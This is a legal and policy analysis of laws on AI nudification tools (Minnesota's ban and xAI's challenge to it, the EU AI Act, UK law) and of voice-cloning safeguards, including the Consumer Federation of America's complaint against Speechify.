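xAI says it forbids users to nudify real people. It told a court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images, and it has sued users who it says got around them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The company also reported that in 2026 it had suspended over 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to 244 arrests. The state cites the same numbers as proof of how much illegal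 material Grok makes. They are reasonable evidence of both.

### The lawsuit from July to November 2026

*Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2026) reports that the ban passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. The governor signed the bill on 7 May. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

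Two days later the company asked for a temporary restraining order to block the law until the court could hold a proper hearing. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. He noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing, a delay that "suggests that harm is not immediate". The law took effect on 1 August.

xAI then pursued a preliminary injunction. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers the challenger's chance of winning, whether it faces harm that money cannot repair, the harm to the other side, and the public interest. The federal Justice Department weighed in on 18 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, it took no position on the injunction, but argued that the Minnesota law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state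 rules could slow the AI industry.

Frank denied the injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his view that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also found "without hesitation" that the equities favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not discuss xAI's chance of winning, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling left the First Amendment question open.

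xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold during the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges normally consider the challenger's chance of winning before they grant such a request, so the panel may have found xAI's free-speech argument persuasive. It may also have thought that penalties of this size justified a pause. Earlier in 2026 the same court had upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, in a case where the trial judge had also counted delay against the challengers.

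It is also unclear whether the pause protects anyone besides xAI. xAI asked the trial court to bar enforcement against xAI, and Ellison is the only defendant. If the appeals court's order is equally narrow, a woman could still sue a nudify site under the law.

The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when the law professor Jeff Kosseff wrote that the case may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable (Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*).

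### Liability without knowledge

xAI's most serious objection is that it can be liable however hard it tries to prevent fake nudes. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's complaint criticises the lack of a "safe harbor" for good-faith efforts. In an interview, MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Kosseff described the law as "basically strict liability" and considered this one of several strong arguments for xAI.

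In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, whether or not they knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that such a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. A company that owes up to half a million dollars for each picture its filters miss has a similar reason to refuse doubtful requests, including many lawful ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because a bookseller doesn't write the books, whereas Grok generates the picture and xAI can test in advance what it will generate.

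The state replied that xAI "knows how to identify and quantify illegal uses" and cannot ignore them. That would be a good answer if HF 1606 required knowledge, but it doesn't, so the law would treat xAI the same as the developer in Tokyo who told the Tech Transparency Project that he had no idea what the image model in his app could do.

### The lawful pictures it covers

Fortune reports that xAI also objects to the law's coverage of images that the person depicted agreed to or even created. The state answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true of most such adults, and the legislature had reason to distrust claims of consent, since no site in the survey by Gibson and colleagues tried to verify it. But because the law applies regardless of consent, it gives sellers no reason to start checking for it.

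The dispute over images of politicians is harder for the state. News From The States reports that xAI's complaint included an AI picture President Trump had posted of himself, the vice president and several cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The state's lawyers responded that the law doesn't cover satire because no reasonable person would take it for fact. They also suggested that someone who wants to show a politician as a shirtless strongman could use Photoshop, but no one would need that alternative if satire were already exempt.

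The text also protects satirists less than the state claims. The test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, and a viewer who knows the scene is a joke may still think the bare chest is real.

News From The States also reports the argument that the law doesn't adequately define "intimate parts". The law's list of body parts is quite specific, so this is a weak complaint about vagueness. It is stronger as an objection to the law's breadth, especially since the state's lawyers accept that the ban covers altering an image of a clothed person to show them in a Speedo.

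Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) compares HF 1606 with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld the older law in 2020 because it was narrow and exempted cases unlikely to cause harm. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Techdirt calls the new law "ridiculously overbroad" and says one limited to AI-generated child sexual abuse material might have survived.

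Kosseff was more cautious. He thought political speech was easier to defend than fake nudes, so Minnesota had a better case for its law than California had for its election deepfake law, which a court mostly blocked in 2025.

### Regulating a tool or regulating speech

Minnesota's main defence is that HF 1606 regulates a tool. The state's lawyers compared the law with the federal ban on devices that break digital locks, which appeals courts have treated as a rule about conduct. One of those courts likened selling such a device to selling lock picks for breaking into a bookshop.

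However, customers use Grok to get the picture itself, whereas software that unlocks a film has served its function before anyone watches the film. Whether the ban applies also depends on what the picture shows. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by its content must pass strict scrutiny, even if the law's purpose is harmless. A court could well apply that rule to the ban.

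The state also argued that xAI had no free-speech rights at stake because users create the pictures, and that xAI could not claim to represent users whom it bans and sues for making them. Kosseff considers it unsettled whether the rights belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the picture. He guessed that courts would consider all three.

The state has a stronger argument about proof. xAI challenged the law as a whole, so under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Minnesota can clearly prohibit AI images of child sexual abuse. According to the state, xAI gave examples of lawful pictures but no figures for how common they are. The appeals court could reject the challenge for that reason and leave companies to contest particular penalties later.

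The state also relied on *Grokster*, quoting the Supreme Court's remark that suing a distributor may be the "only practical alternative" when too many people are misusing its product. But the Court also required proof that the distributor had promoted the misuse, a condition Minnesota did not adopt.

### Would a law on advertising be safer?

The First Amendment protects advertising less than most other speech, and it doesn't protect an offer to do something illegal. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that a newspaper stop sorting job ads into columns for men and women in a city that prohibited employers from choosing workers by sex. The Court reasoned that the newspaper had no more right to carry ads for illegal hiring than ads for narcotics.

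In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court set out the test that judges still use:

1. The advertisement must concern lawful activity and not be misleading, or it gets no protection.
2. If it passes, the government needs a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. It must not go further than necessary.

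New York failed the last step in that case because the Court thought a narrower rule might have worked. To save energy, the state had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity.

RAINN's testimony quoted a slogan from nudify ads, "Undress Any Girl You Want". The state's simplest argument for restricting the slogan is that it fails the first step because it promotes an illegal activity. That argument works only if making a fake nude is illegal, and the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions punish publishing one, not making one. If making one in private is lawful, the state has to justify its restriction under the other three steps. It would have a good chance of doing so, given the harm to the women in the pictures.

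Minnesota's advertising rule avoids this gap because HF 1606 makes supplying the tool illegal, so an ad for it offers an illegal service. The rule therefore depends on the ban. If the Eighth Circuit decides that Minnesota cannot prohibit consensual nudes or images of shirtless politicians, ads for those uses will again promote something lawful.

A more cautious legislature could ban supplying a tool that the seller markets for making nudes of people without their consent. The Supreme Court upheld a similar rule in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop could tell whether it was marketing a pipe for drug use, because it chose how to display the pipe. In *Casbah v. Thone* (1981), which Minnesota cites, the Eighth Circuit upheld a ban on ads whose purpose was even partly to promote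 the sale of drug paraphernalia. The judges hearing xAI's appeal would normally have to follow that decision.

Drug use was already illegal in those cases, so a law on nudify tools modelled on them would also need a valid prohibition on making the pictures. With that prohibition in place, the law would avoid most of xAI's objections, because a seller would be liable for its own choice of words, and tools marketed for satire or to consenting adults would fall outside the law. Prosecutors could also use ads simply as evidence of intent, since the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment allows a defendant's words to be used as evidence of intent.

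### What an advertising test would miss at xAI

Such a law would work against the sites that promise to undress ex-girlfriends, but it probably wouldn't have applied to Grok. "Spicy" suggests sexual content, but it could just as well describe pictures of invented people or consenting adults. xAI can also point to suspended accounts and lawsuits against users, unlike the nudify sites that displayed a notice about consent and accepted any photograph.

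xAI had little need to advertise undressing anyway. On X, people could see pictures that others had edited and posted, and could then ask Grok for the same thing. Those posts promoted the tool far more explicitly than the name of a mode did, but xAI's customers wrote them. Treating them as the seller's advertising would make any company with a popular product responsible for whatever its users boast about.

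The evidence of what the company knew is better. In a stock-market filing quoted in the state's brief, SpaceX acknowledged that third parties "have in the past used" its AI technologies for improper purposes. After *Cox*, such knowledge wouldn't be enough for liability in a copyright case. A state can choose a different rule for privacy, but it then has to regulate something other than advertising.

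Minnesota could keep its ban on the function but limit it to nudity without consent, and hold a company liable only if it knew about the problem or lacked reasonable safeguards. Arkansas's 2025 law already uses a reasonable-safeguards standard. xAI could meet such a standard more easily than most developers, since it told the Minnesota court that it can selectively switch off the relevant image-editing feature.

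Judges and juries would have to decide what counts as reasonable, which is harder than checking what an advertisement says. But investigators could supply much of the evidence by testing the products. When the Tech Transparency Project ran such tests in April 2026, Grok refused to undress the women in the test pictures, while other apps in the same stores complied. With those results, an attorney general would have a good case against the other apps and a weaker one against xAI, unless many users were still getting past Grok's protections.

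## European rules on nudification tools and their advertising

The European Union's ban on nudification tools depends on what a tool is for and how well its maker guards against misuse, so advertising still matters, whereas Minnesota's ban depends on what a tool can do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

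### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the Act now prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider is a company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. It breaks the ban in either of two situations:

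1. Making the prohibited material is the system's "intended purpose".
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer (a person or business that uses the system) breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore covers a business that sells fake nudes of actresses, but not a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. The classmate has to rely on national criminal law.

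The ban covers fewer pictures than Minnesota's. According to the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the ban does not apply to realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. An app that can only put a woman in a bikini is therefore lawful under this provision, although the Tech Transparency Project would have counted it as a nudify app.

Pictures made with consent are also lawful, but a company that sells them should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox ticked by the customer would hardly be enough, since the customer may not be the person in the photograph.

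### How advertising defines a system's purpose

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". An authority can therefore establish the purpose of a nudify site largely from its home page. The Act makes advertisements part of the definition, whereas in *Grokster* they were only evidence of intent.

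US law on nudify tools has nothing similar. The marketing test for tools that break digital locks comes close, but it applies to only one prohibition. American drug regulators also use a company's advertising to determine what a product is for. The EU definition applies throughout the AI Act, so advertising can also bring a product under the Act's other rules. For example, a company that advertises its software as a way to choose among job applicants may have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to such software from December 2027.

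The definition covers more than app-store listings. If a developer presents an app to Apple as a pet-portrait tool but advertises it to Facebook users for making sexual deepfakes, the ad counts too. A banner that the provider wrote for its affiliates would probably count as well, but an independent blogger's recommendation would not, because the provider did not supply it.

A tool's purpose is harder to establish when its operator's materials conflict. The definition lists several kinds of material without ranking them, so an operator that advertises its site as able to undress anyone could argue that the consent clause in its terms of service describes the real purpose. That argument is weak if the site never checks for consent.

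### Two sellers of the same model

Suppose Hemline, the imaginary clothes-changing app, has a rival called Pleat, built on the same open image model. Hemline runs its ad about seeing a classmate without the dress, while Pleat advertises its app only for making catalogue photographs.

| What both apps do | Hemline | Pleat |
|---|---|---|
| Undress real people on request, with no filter | Banned | Banned, because the result is foreseeable and there are no safeguards |
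| Block nearly all such requests, though a few users get around the filter | Banned, because of the advertised purpose | Allowed, if the filter is adequate and the company corrects misuse |
| Never produce nudes | Probably allowed, because the ban covers only systems that make the material | Allowed |

The advertising changes the outcome only in the middle row, and few companies would build a good filter and then advertise undressing. It mainly affects what the authority has to prove. A screenshot of the ad and a test showing that the app works may be enough against Hemline. With Pleat, the authority has to show that it can reproduce the result, and then argue about which safeguards were reasonable.

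Careful wording might protect Pleat in an American copyright case after *Cox*, but under the AI Act it also needs a filter that works.

### Objections to the ban

Developers of general image models have reason to worry about what counts as an adequate filter, because the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals also accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that users can get around even OpenAI's and Google's filters. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, but the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

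The problem is worse for open models, because their developers can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies. According to Köver, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warns that making these developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse free research and leave the market to a few large companies.

The legislators required only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, given how its developer releases it. Someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version. This protects a developer whose model must be retrained before it can generate realistic nudes of real people, but gives less protection to one whose model can do so once installed.

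Another objection is that the ban duplicates existing crimes. The European Union acknowledges that the same conduct may also break criminal law, and tells member states not to punish anyone twice for it. The better reply is that the existing crimes mainly concern people who make or share the images, while a ban on supply can apply before anyone has uploaded a photograph. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

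*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes the prohibitions as rushed and argues that legislators should have used the Act's regular review of banned practices. The regulation's recitals mention that review but say the spread of these tools made an amendment necessary. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped steer the bill through the European Parliament, stressed that the apps harm real people, "overwhelmingly women". The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the June 2026 vote, quotes him as calling the result "an outright ban". That overstates the result, because a general image tool with adequate safeguards remains lawful.

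### Enforcement and sellers outside Europe

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify seller with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. An order to withdraw the tool from the European market would probably hurt the seller more.

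The Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system if the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. It therefore supervises Grok on X. A national authority generally supervises a small nudify site that runs on someone else's open model.

Some countries were barely ready to enforce the ban. Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a statement from its Green party, Grüne (2026). Germany gave the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act. The European Commission says individuals can also enforce the ban directly in court, so victims don't have to wait for a regulator.

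*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. Their main safeguards appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking customers to confirm that they had consent.

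Mantzarlis also describes a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The test shows that the tools work, but the person did not exist, so the results were not prohibited images. The test also can't show whether a site would have refused a photograph of a real person. The article suggests letting testers use real photographs that people have donated for the purpose, which would give regulators better evidence.

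The ban applies to providers wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but a company in the Seychelles can ignore a fine as easily as an American judgment. The Commission has therefore also turned to intermediaries. On the day the ban began, it sent requests for information under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, asking Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudify apps off their services. It had not yet accused the companies of breaking the law.

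*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further, with legal duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. Such a page advertises undressing a particular woman, but its owner may neither supply nor use the tool. The researchers want the ban to cover these sites too.

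### Britain's offence of supplying a nudify tool

Britain, which is outside the EU, created a criminal offence in section 99 of its Crime and Policing Act 2026, titled *Purported intimate image generators*. It applies to anyone who "makes or adapts a thing", or who "supplies or offers to supply" one, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The words "for use as" refer to the tool's purpose, so a slogan about undressing women would be strong evidence against its seller.

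An advertisement alone is less certain to be an offence. English courts have traditionally distinguished an offer from an invitation to do business. In *Partridge v Crittenden* (1968), the High Court held that a man who advertised wild birds in a magazine had not offered them for sale. A nudify site that produces images for users is clearly supplying something, but an affiliate who only posts its banner might rely on that case.

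The Act became law on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date it would take effect, but that date probably does not apply to the whole Act. The government's legislation website still listed other parts as not in force that summer, including a similar offence concerning *Child sexual abuse image-generators*. It is therefore unclear whether prosecutors can use section 99 yet.

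The new offence overlaps little with Britain's older ones, which concern users. Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. A customer can therefore commit a crime even if the picture stays private, unlike under the US Take It Down Act. Prosecutors might already have been able to charge a seller with encouraging or assisting that crime, but section 99 lets them focus on the tool.

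Ofcom, the communications regulator, has acted under online safety law. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, one of the companies San Francisco is suing, £50,000 for running a nudify site without proper age checks. The age-check duty is meant to keep children from seeing pornography, so the company could have complied by checking its customers' ages and still made fake nude images of women. Ofcom also opened a formal investigation after the public outcry over Grok's images, according to the solicitor Helen Holder.

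### An ad for an app that could not undress anyone

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's own regulator, considers what an ad implies. In January 2026, a YouTube ad for the app PixVideo showed a young woman with red scribble over her midriff, then the same woman with parts of her skin exposed. The text read "Erase anything", followed by a heart-eyes emoji. Eight people complained, according to Decision Marketing's *ASA steps into ‘nudification’ row with first AI tool ad ban*.

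The company, Saeta Tech, replied that the app "did not support, and was not designed to enable" removing clothes. The ASA accepted that the app did not allow nude images but upheld the complaints. It concluded that the ad presented the woman as a sexual object and condoned exposing women's bodies without their consent.

The ruling barred the ad from appearing again in the same form, according to AI Power's *Ad for AI editing app banned over ‘remove anything’ claim*. The ASA cannot fine an advertiser or compensate the people an ad harms. If a company keeps breaking the rules, the ASA can ask platforms to refuse its ads and can refer the company to officials with legal powers. Saeta Tech had already gone further than the ruling required by withdrawing the ad and suspending all its advertising for an internal review, according to Lewis Silkin's *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool* (2026).

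The ASA also has no power to order changes to an app. It could ban a suggestive ad for an app that blocked nudity, but it might have no grounds to ban an ad for a working nudify tool if the ad showed only an innocuous use, such as editing holiday photographs.

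## Voice-cloning services and the Speechify complaint

Most companies that sell voice cloning advertise it for harmless purposes, and many customers use it that way. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025) lists audio editing, film dubbing and automated narration. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds replacement voices for people who can no longer speak. Sellers can attract fraudsters without mentioning fraud, so a regulator will usually not find a slogan as damaging as "undress any girl". The case against a seller therefore has to rest mainly on its safeguards.

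### How much fraud involves a cloned voice?

In a typical scam, a caller who sounds like a relative claims to need money urgently. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a Philadelphia lawyer, Gary Schildhorn, who heard a voice like his son's say tearfully that he was in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn was about to wire money when his real son phoned.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what these calls cost. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), people reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, but that FTC figure covers all imposter scams, including those in which a caller pretends to be a tax official in his own voice. CyberScoop's *The FTC’s AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026) attributes a narrower figure to the FBI, nearly $900 million for scams that cloned the voices of distressed relatives. That would be about a quarter of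 the FTC's total for all imposter scams, which seems too high for one type.

Victims' accounts are similarly limited, because a frightened person on the phone may not be able to tell a clone from an actor. A woman told Consumer Reports that a caller "sounded exactly like my Nate", but scammers imitated grandchildren before AI. Investigators can sometimes identify the software. In 2024 a political consultant and a magician used software from ElevenLabs to clone President Biden's voice for a robocall that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

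### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Its researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards, so the results do not show how common weak safeguards are across the market. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product from publicly available audio.

| Product | Check on consent | Result |
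|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The user ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Researchers easily made a clone |
| Resemble AI | The user records audio in real time | Researchers got around the check by playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | The user records a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective, though a clone from another service could read the statement |

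The details about Resemble AI and Descript come from NBC Miami. In its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports counted four companies that failed to take basic steps. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports five products with easily bypassed safeguards, presumably because it also counts Resemble AI.

Descript had the best check on consent, but it was one of four companies that asked users only for a name and an email address, which would make a fraudster hard to trace. Consumer Reports recommended that companies also collect payment-card details, watermark the audio and block phrases that scammers often use.

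At most, the marketing hinted at harmful uses. Lovo said its celebrity voice generators produced a voice "that sounds exactly like a well-known public figure", and suggested having a favourite celebrity sing "Happy Birthday". Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, told a Senate subcommittee that a Google search for "voice impersonation tools" returned several sponsored results. But an impersonation tool could be meant for comedians, and Google may have matched the ads to the search without the sellers choosing those words.

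In August 2025 Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the FTC. According to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, the organization asked the agency to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. It also asked state attorneys general to investigate voice-cloning apps.

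### What the Speechify testers could do

On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. UCLA law students helped prepare the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The complaint is not a lawsuit, and the agencies do not have to act on it.

Cliff Weitzman started Speechify, which is based in Miami, to help with his own dyslexia. Its main product reads text aloud and offers more than 1,000 voices, including licensed ones from Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. A related service, Speechify Studio, clones a voice from a recording of five to 60 seconds. The cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, although the federation says customers have to pay for a full year.

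The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. Studio prompted them to read a script aloud but accepted a pre-recorded clip of different words. They could also skip the script by uploading an audio file. Then they ticked a box to confirm they had the right to use the voice.

Speechify's cloned and ready-made voices read every scam script the testers entered. In one, a grandchild begged for $5,000 in bail and asked the listener not to tell Mom and Dad. In another, a boss wanted an employee to buy five $100 gift cards. The testers also had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

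Two other scripts, from a fake parcel company and a fake tax official, are weaker evidence about cloning because any computer voice could read them. A word filter would also be awkward for a company whose customers use its service to listen to books, because it would have to block the grandchild's plea without blocking the same scene in a crime novel.

### The advertising and the two kinds of claim

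The federation's best evidence from Speechify's marketing is a 2022 blog post that recommended a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for pranks and entertainment. The platform listed the voice only as "Mr. President", and the federation found no sign that Obama had agreed to it. Speechify supplied this voice itself, so it cannot blame a customer for choosing whom to imitate. The post acknowledged that people use public figures' voices for deepfakes but left it to users to behave responsibly.

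Speechify's website also said that its technology could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and invited visitors to sample the voice of "a loved one". The federation calls the second line an explicit invitation to clone someone without their knowledge. That reads too much into the line, because a loved one can agree to have their voice cloned. A suggestion to phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice would be far more damaging to Speechify.

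The federation argues that Speechify's lack of checks is an unfair practice because fraud and impersonation cause substantial injury, which people cannot reasonably avoid when they have no control over who uploads their voice. It also argues that better checks are affordable and that leaving them out benefits customers only by making sign-up slightly easier.

The federation also accuses Speechify of deception, mainly because the script and the tick box look like safeguards but do not work. Speechify could plausibly answer that it shows the script to help users record a clear sample. The federation makes a similar claim about the limits on free accounts, although it acknowledges that the download limit is meant to make money, not to prevent misuse. Even if the FTC won a deception claim over the script, Speechify could comply by deleting it, which would make cloning a stranger's voice slightly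 easier.

The simplest deception claim is that Speechify hid its no-refund policy from customers. But a case about refunds would not help people whose voices Speechify's customers had cloned.

Speechify does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. The federation says the company also did not reply to Consumer Reports' questions in 2025. Speechify's terms of service forbid misleading clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, but also state that the company does not systematically review what users submit. No regulator appears to have announced an investigation. Before the complaint, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Speechify and three other companies how they prevented fraud, according to CyberScoop.

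### Would the complaint survive the Rytr standard?

The Speechify complaint has some of the gaps that led two FTC commissioners to set aside the order against Rytr.

| Missing from the Rytr complaint | What the federation offers against Speechify |
|---|---|
| A customer who used the product to deceive someone | Only the testers' own clips |
| Facts showing that the product caused injury or was likely to | National losses from all imposter scams |
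| Evidence that the product lacked lawful uses | None, and it acknowledges that people use Speechify for education, translation and accessibility |
| An allegation that the company knew or should have known of the misuse | Consumer Reports' findings, and Speechify's own warnings about deepfakes |

The federation's complaint is strongest on knowledge. Speechify was one of the companies Consumer Reports tested, so after March 2025 it would struggle to deny knowing that strangers could get past its tick box. But the commissioners would probably also want evidence that Speechify had reason to know customers were exploiting this weakness. The FTC at least had Rytr's usage records, while the federation had no access to Speechify's.

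The complaint would probably fail the Rytr standard as the basis for a lawsuit. It is much stronger as a request for an investigation, because the FTC can demand records that an advocacy group cannot. If those records showed one account cloning dozens of voices and making each one ask for bail money, the FTC would have the evidence it lacked against Rytr.

The FTC also has a practical reason to look at suppliers. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that many scam call centres are in countries where "they don't bat an eye" at the agency's civil cases, according to CyberScoop. A supplier based in Miami would be more likely to take such a case seriously.

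Speechify's lawful uses do not fully answer the unfairness claim. The federation objects to the lack of checks, so the FTC would have to weigh the benefits of cloning without checks, not those of the whole product. Comparing the recording with the script would burden most honest users very little. However, someone who has lost the ability to speak cannot read a consent statement and may have only old recordings. Speechify would need another way to verify such customers, and fraudsters would try to use it too.

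### The argument over Section 230

The federation expects Speechify to invoke Section 230 and argues that the company is at least partly responsible for the audio because it creates the recordings. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a housing website that had made users state discriminatory preferences through drop-down menus. The court reasoned that a website loses immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

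Speechify has a better reply to this than a nudify site would, because its customer types every word of the lie about bail, whereas a nudify site's customer supplies a photograph and the software invents the body. But few grandmothers would believe the lie in a stranger's voice. Since its software produces the imitation, a court could reasonably find that Speechify contributed materially to the fraud.

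The federation also relies on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The parents who sued challenged the product's design, not anything a user had posted. Speechify's failure to compare the recording with the script is also a design choice, so this argument seems sound.

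The federation also quotes a provision that lets states enforce laws "consistent with this section", but this adds little to its argument because the next sentence of the statute bars liability under inconsistent state laws. The states would still have to show that their claims did not treat Speechify as the publisher of someone else's words.

### The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice. It lets a person sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice available to the public without authorisation, as well as the supplier of a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to make unauthorised replicas.

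In its appendix for Tennessee, the Consumer Federation of America relies on the ban on making a voice available and does not argue that Speechify meets the test for tools. That is probably wise, since Speechify's main function is reading text aloud. To meet that test, a plaintiff would have to persuade the court to judge the cloning feature separately, as the FTC did with Rytr's review feature, and then show that the feature is mainly for making unauthorised clones. Speechify does not check whether its clones are authorised, so it may not know how many are.

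The Obama simulator is a much better fit for the ban on making a voice available. Speechify offered the voice itself, so its other uses do not matter, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company knew it lacked permission.

The proposed NO FAKES Act would give more weight to advertising, since its 2025 House version uses much the same three tests as the ban on tools that break digital locks. Only the marketing test would give a plaintiff much chance against Speechify. A plaintiff would argue that "anyone's voice" includes the voices of people who have not consented. Speechify would answer that the phrase describes what the software can do, not whom customers should imitate. The company could easily avoid the argument in future by writing "your voice" instead.

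Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since a Senate committee advanced it in June 2026. If it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, which covers a scammer who pretends to be a tax official but not one who pretends to be a grandson. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals. It also proposed making suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that someone would use their product for impersonation in commerce.

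Brookman and Gedye's *Comments of Consumer Reports* (2024) supported extending the rule to individuals. The National Consumers League's *NCL supports AI liability rule, recommends extending its reach* (2024) reports that the League and six other groups backed liability for AI developers who know or have reason to know that their products facilitate fraud.

Such a rule would make cases against suppliers more worthwhile. The FTC could seek civil penalties, as it can under the Take It Down Act. It could also recover victims' money, which a 2021 Supreme Court decision often prevents it from doing for other Section 5 violations. The supplier provision would also require the proof of knowledge, or reason to know, that Ferguson found missing from the Rytr complaint.

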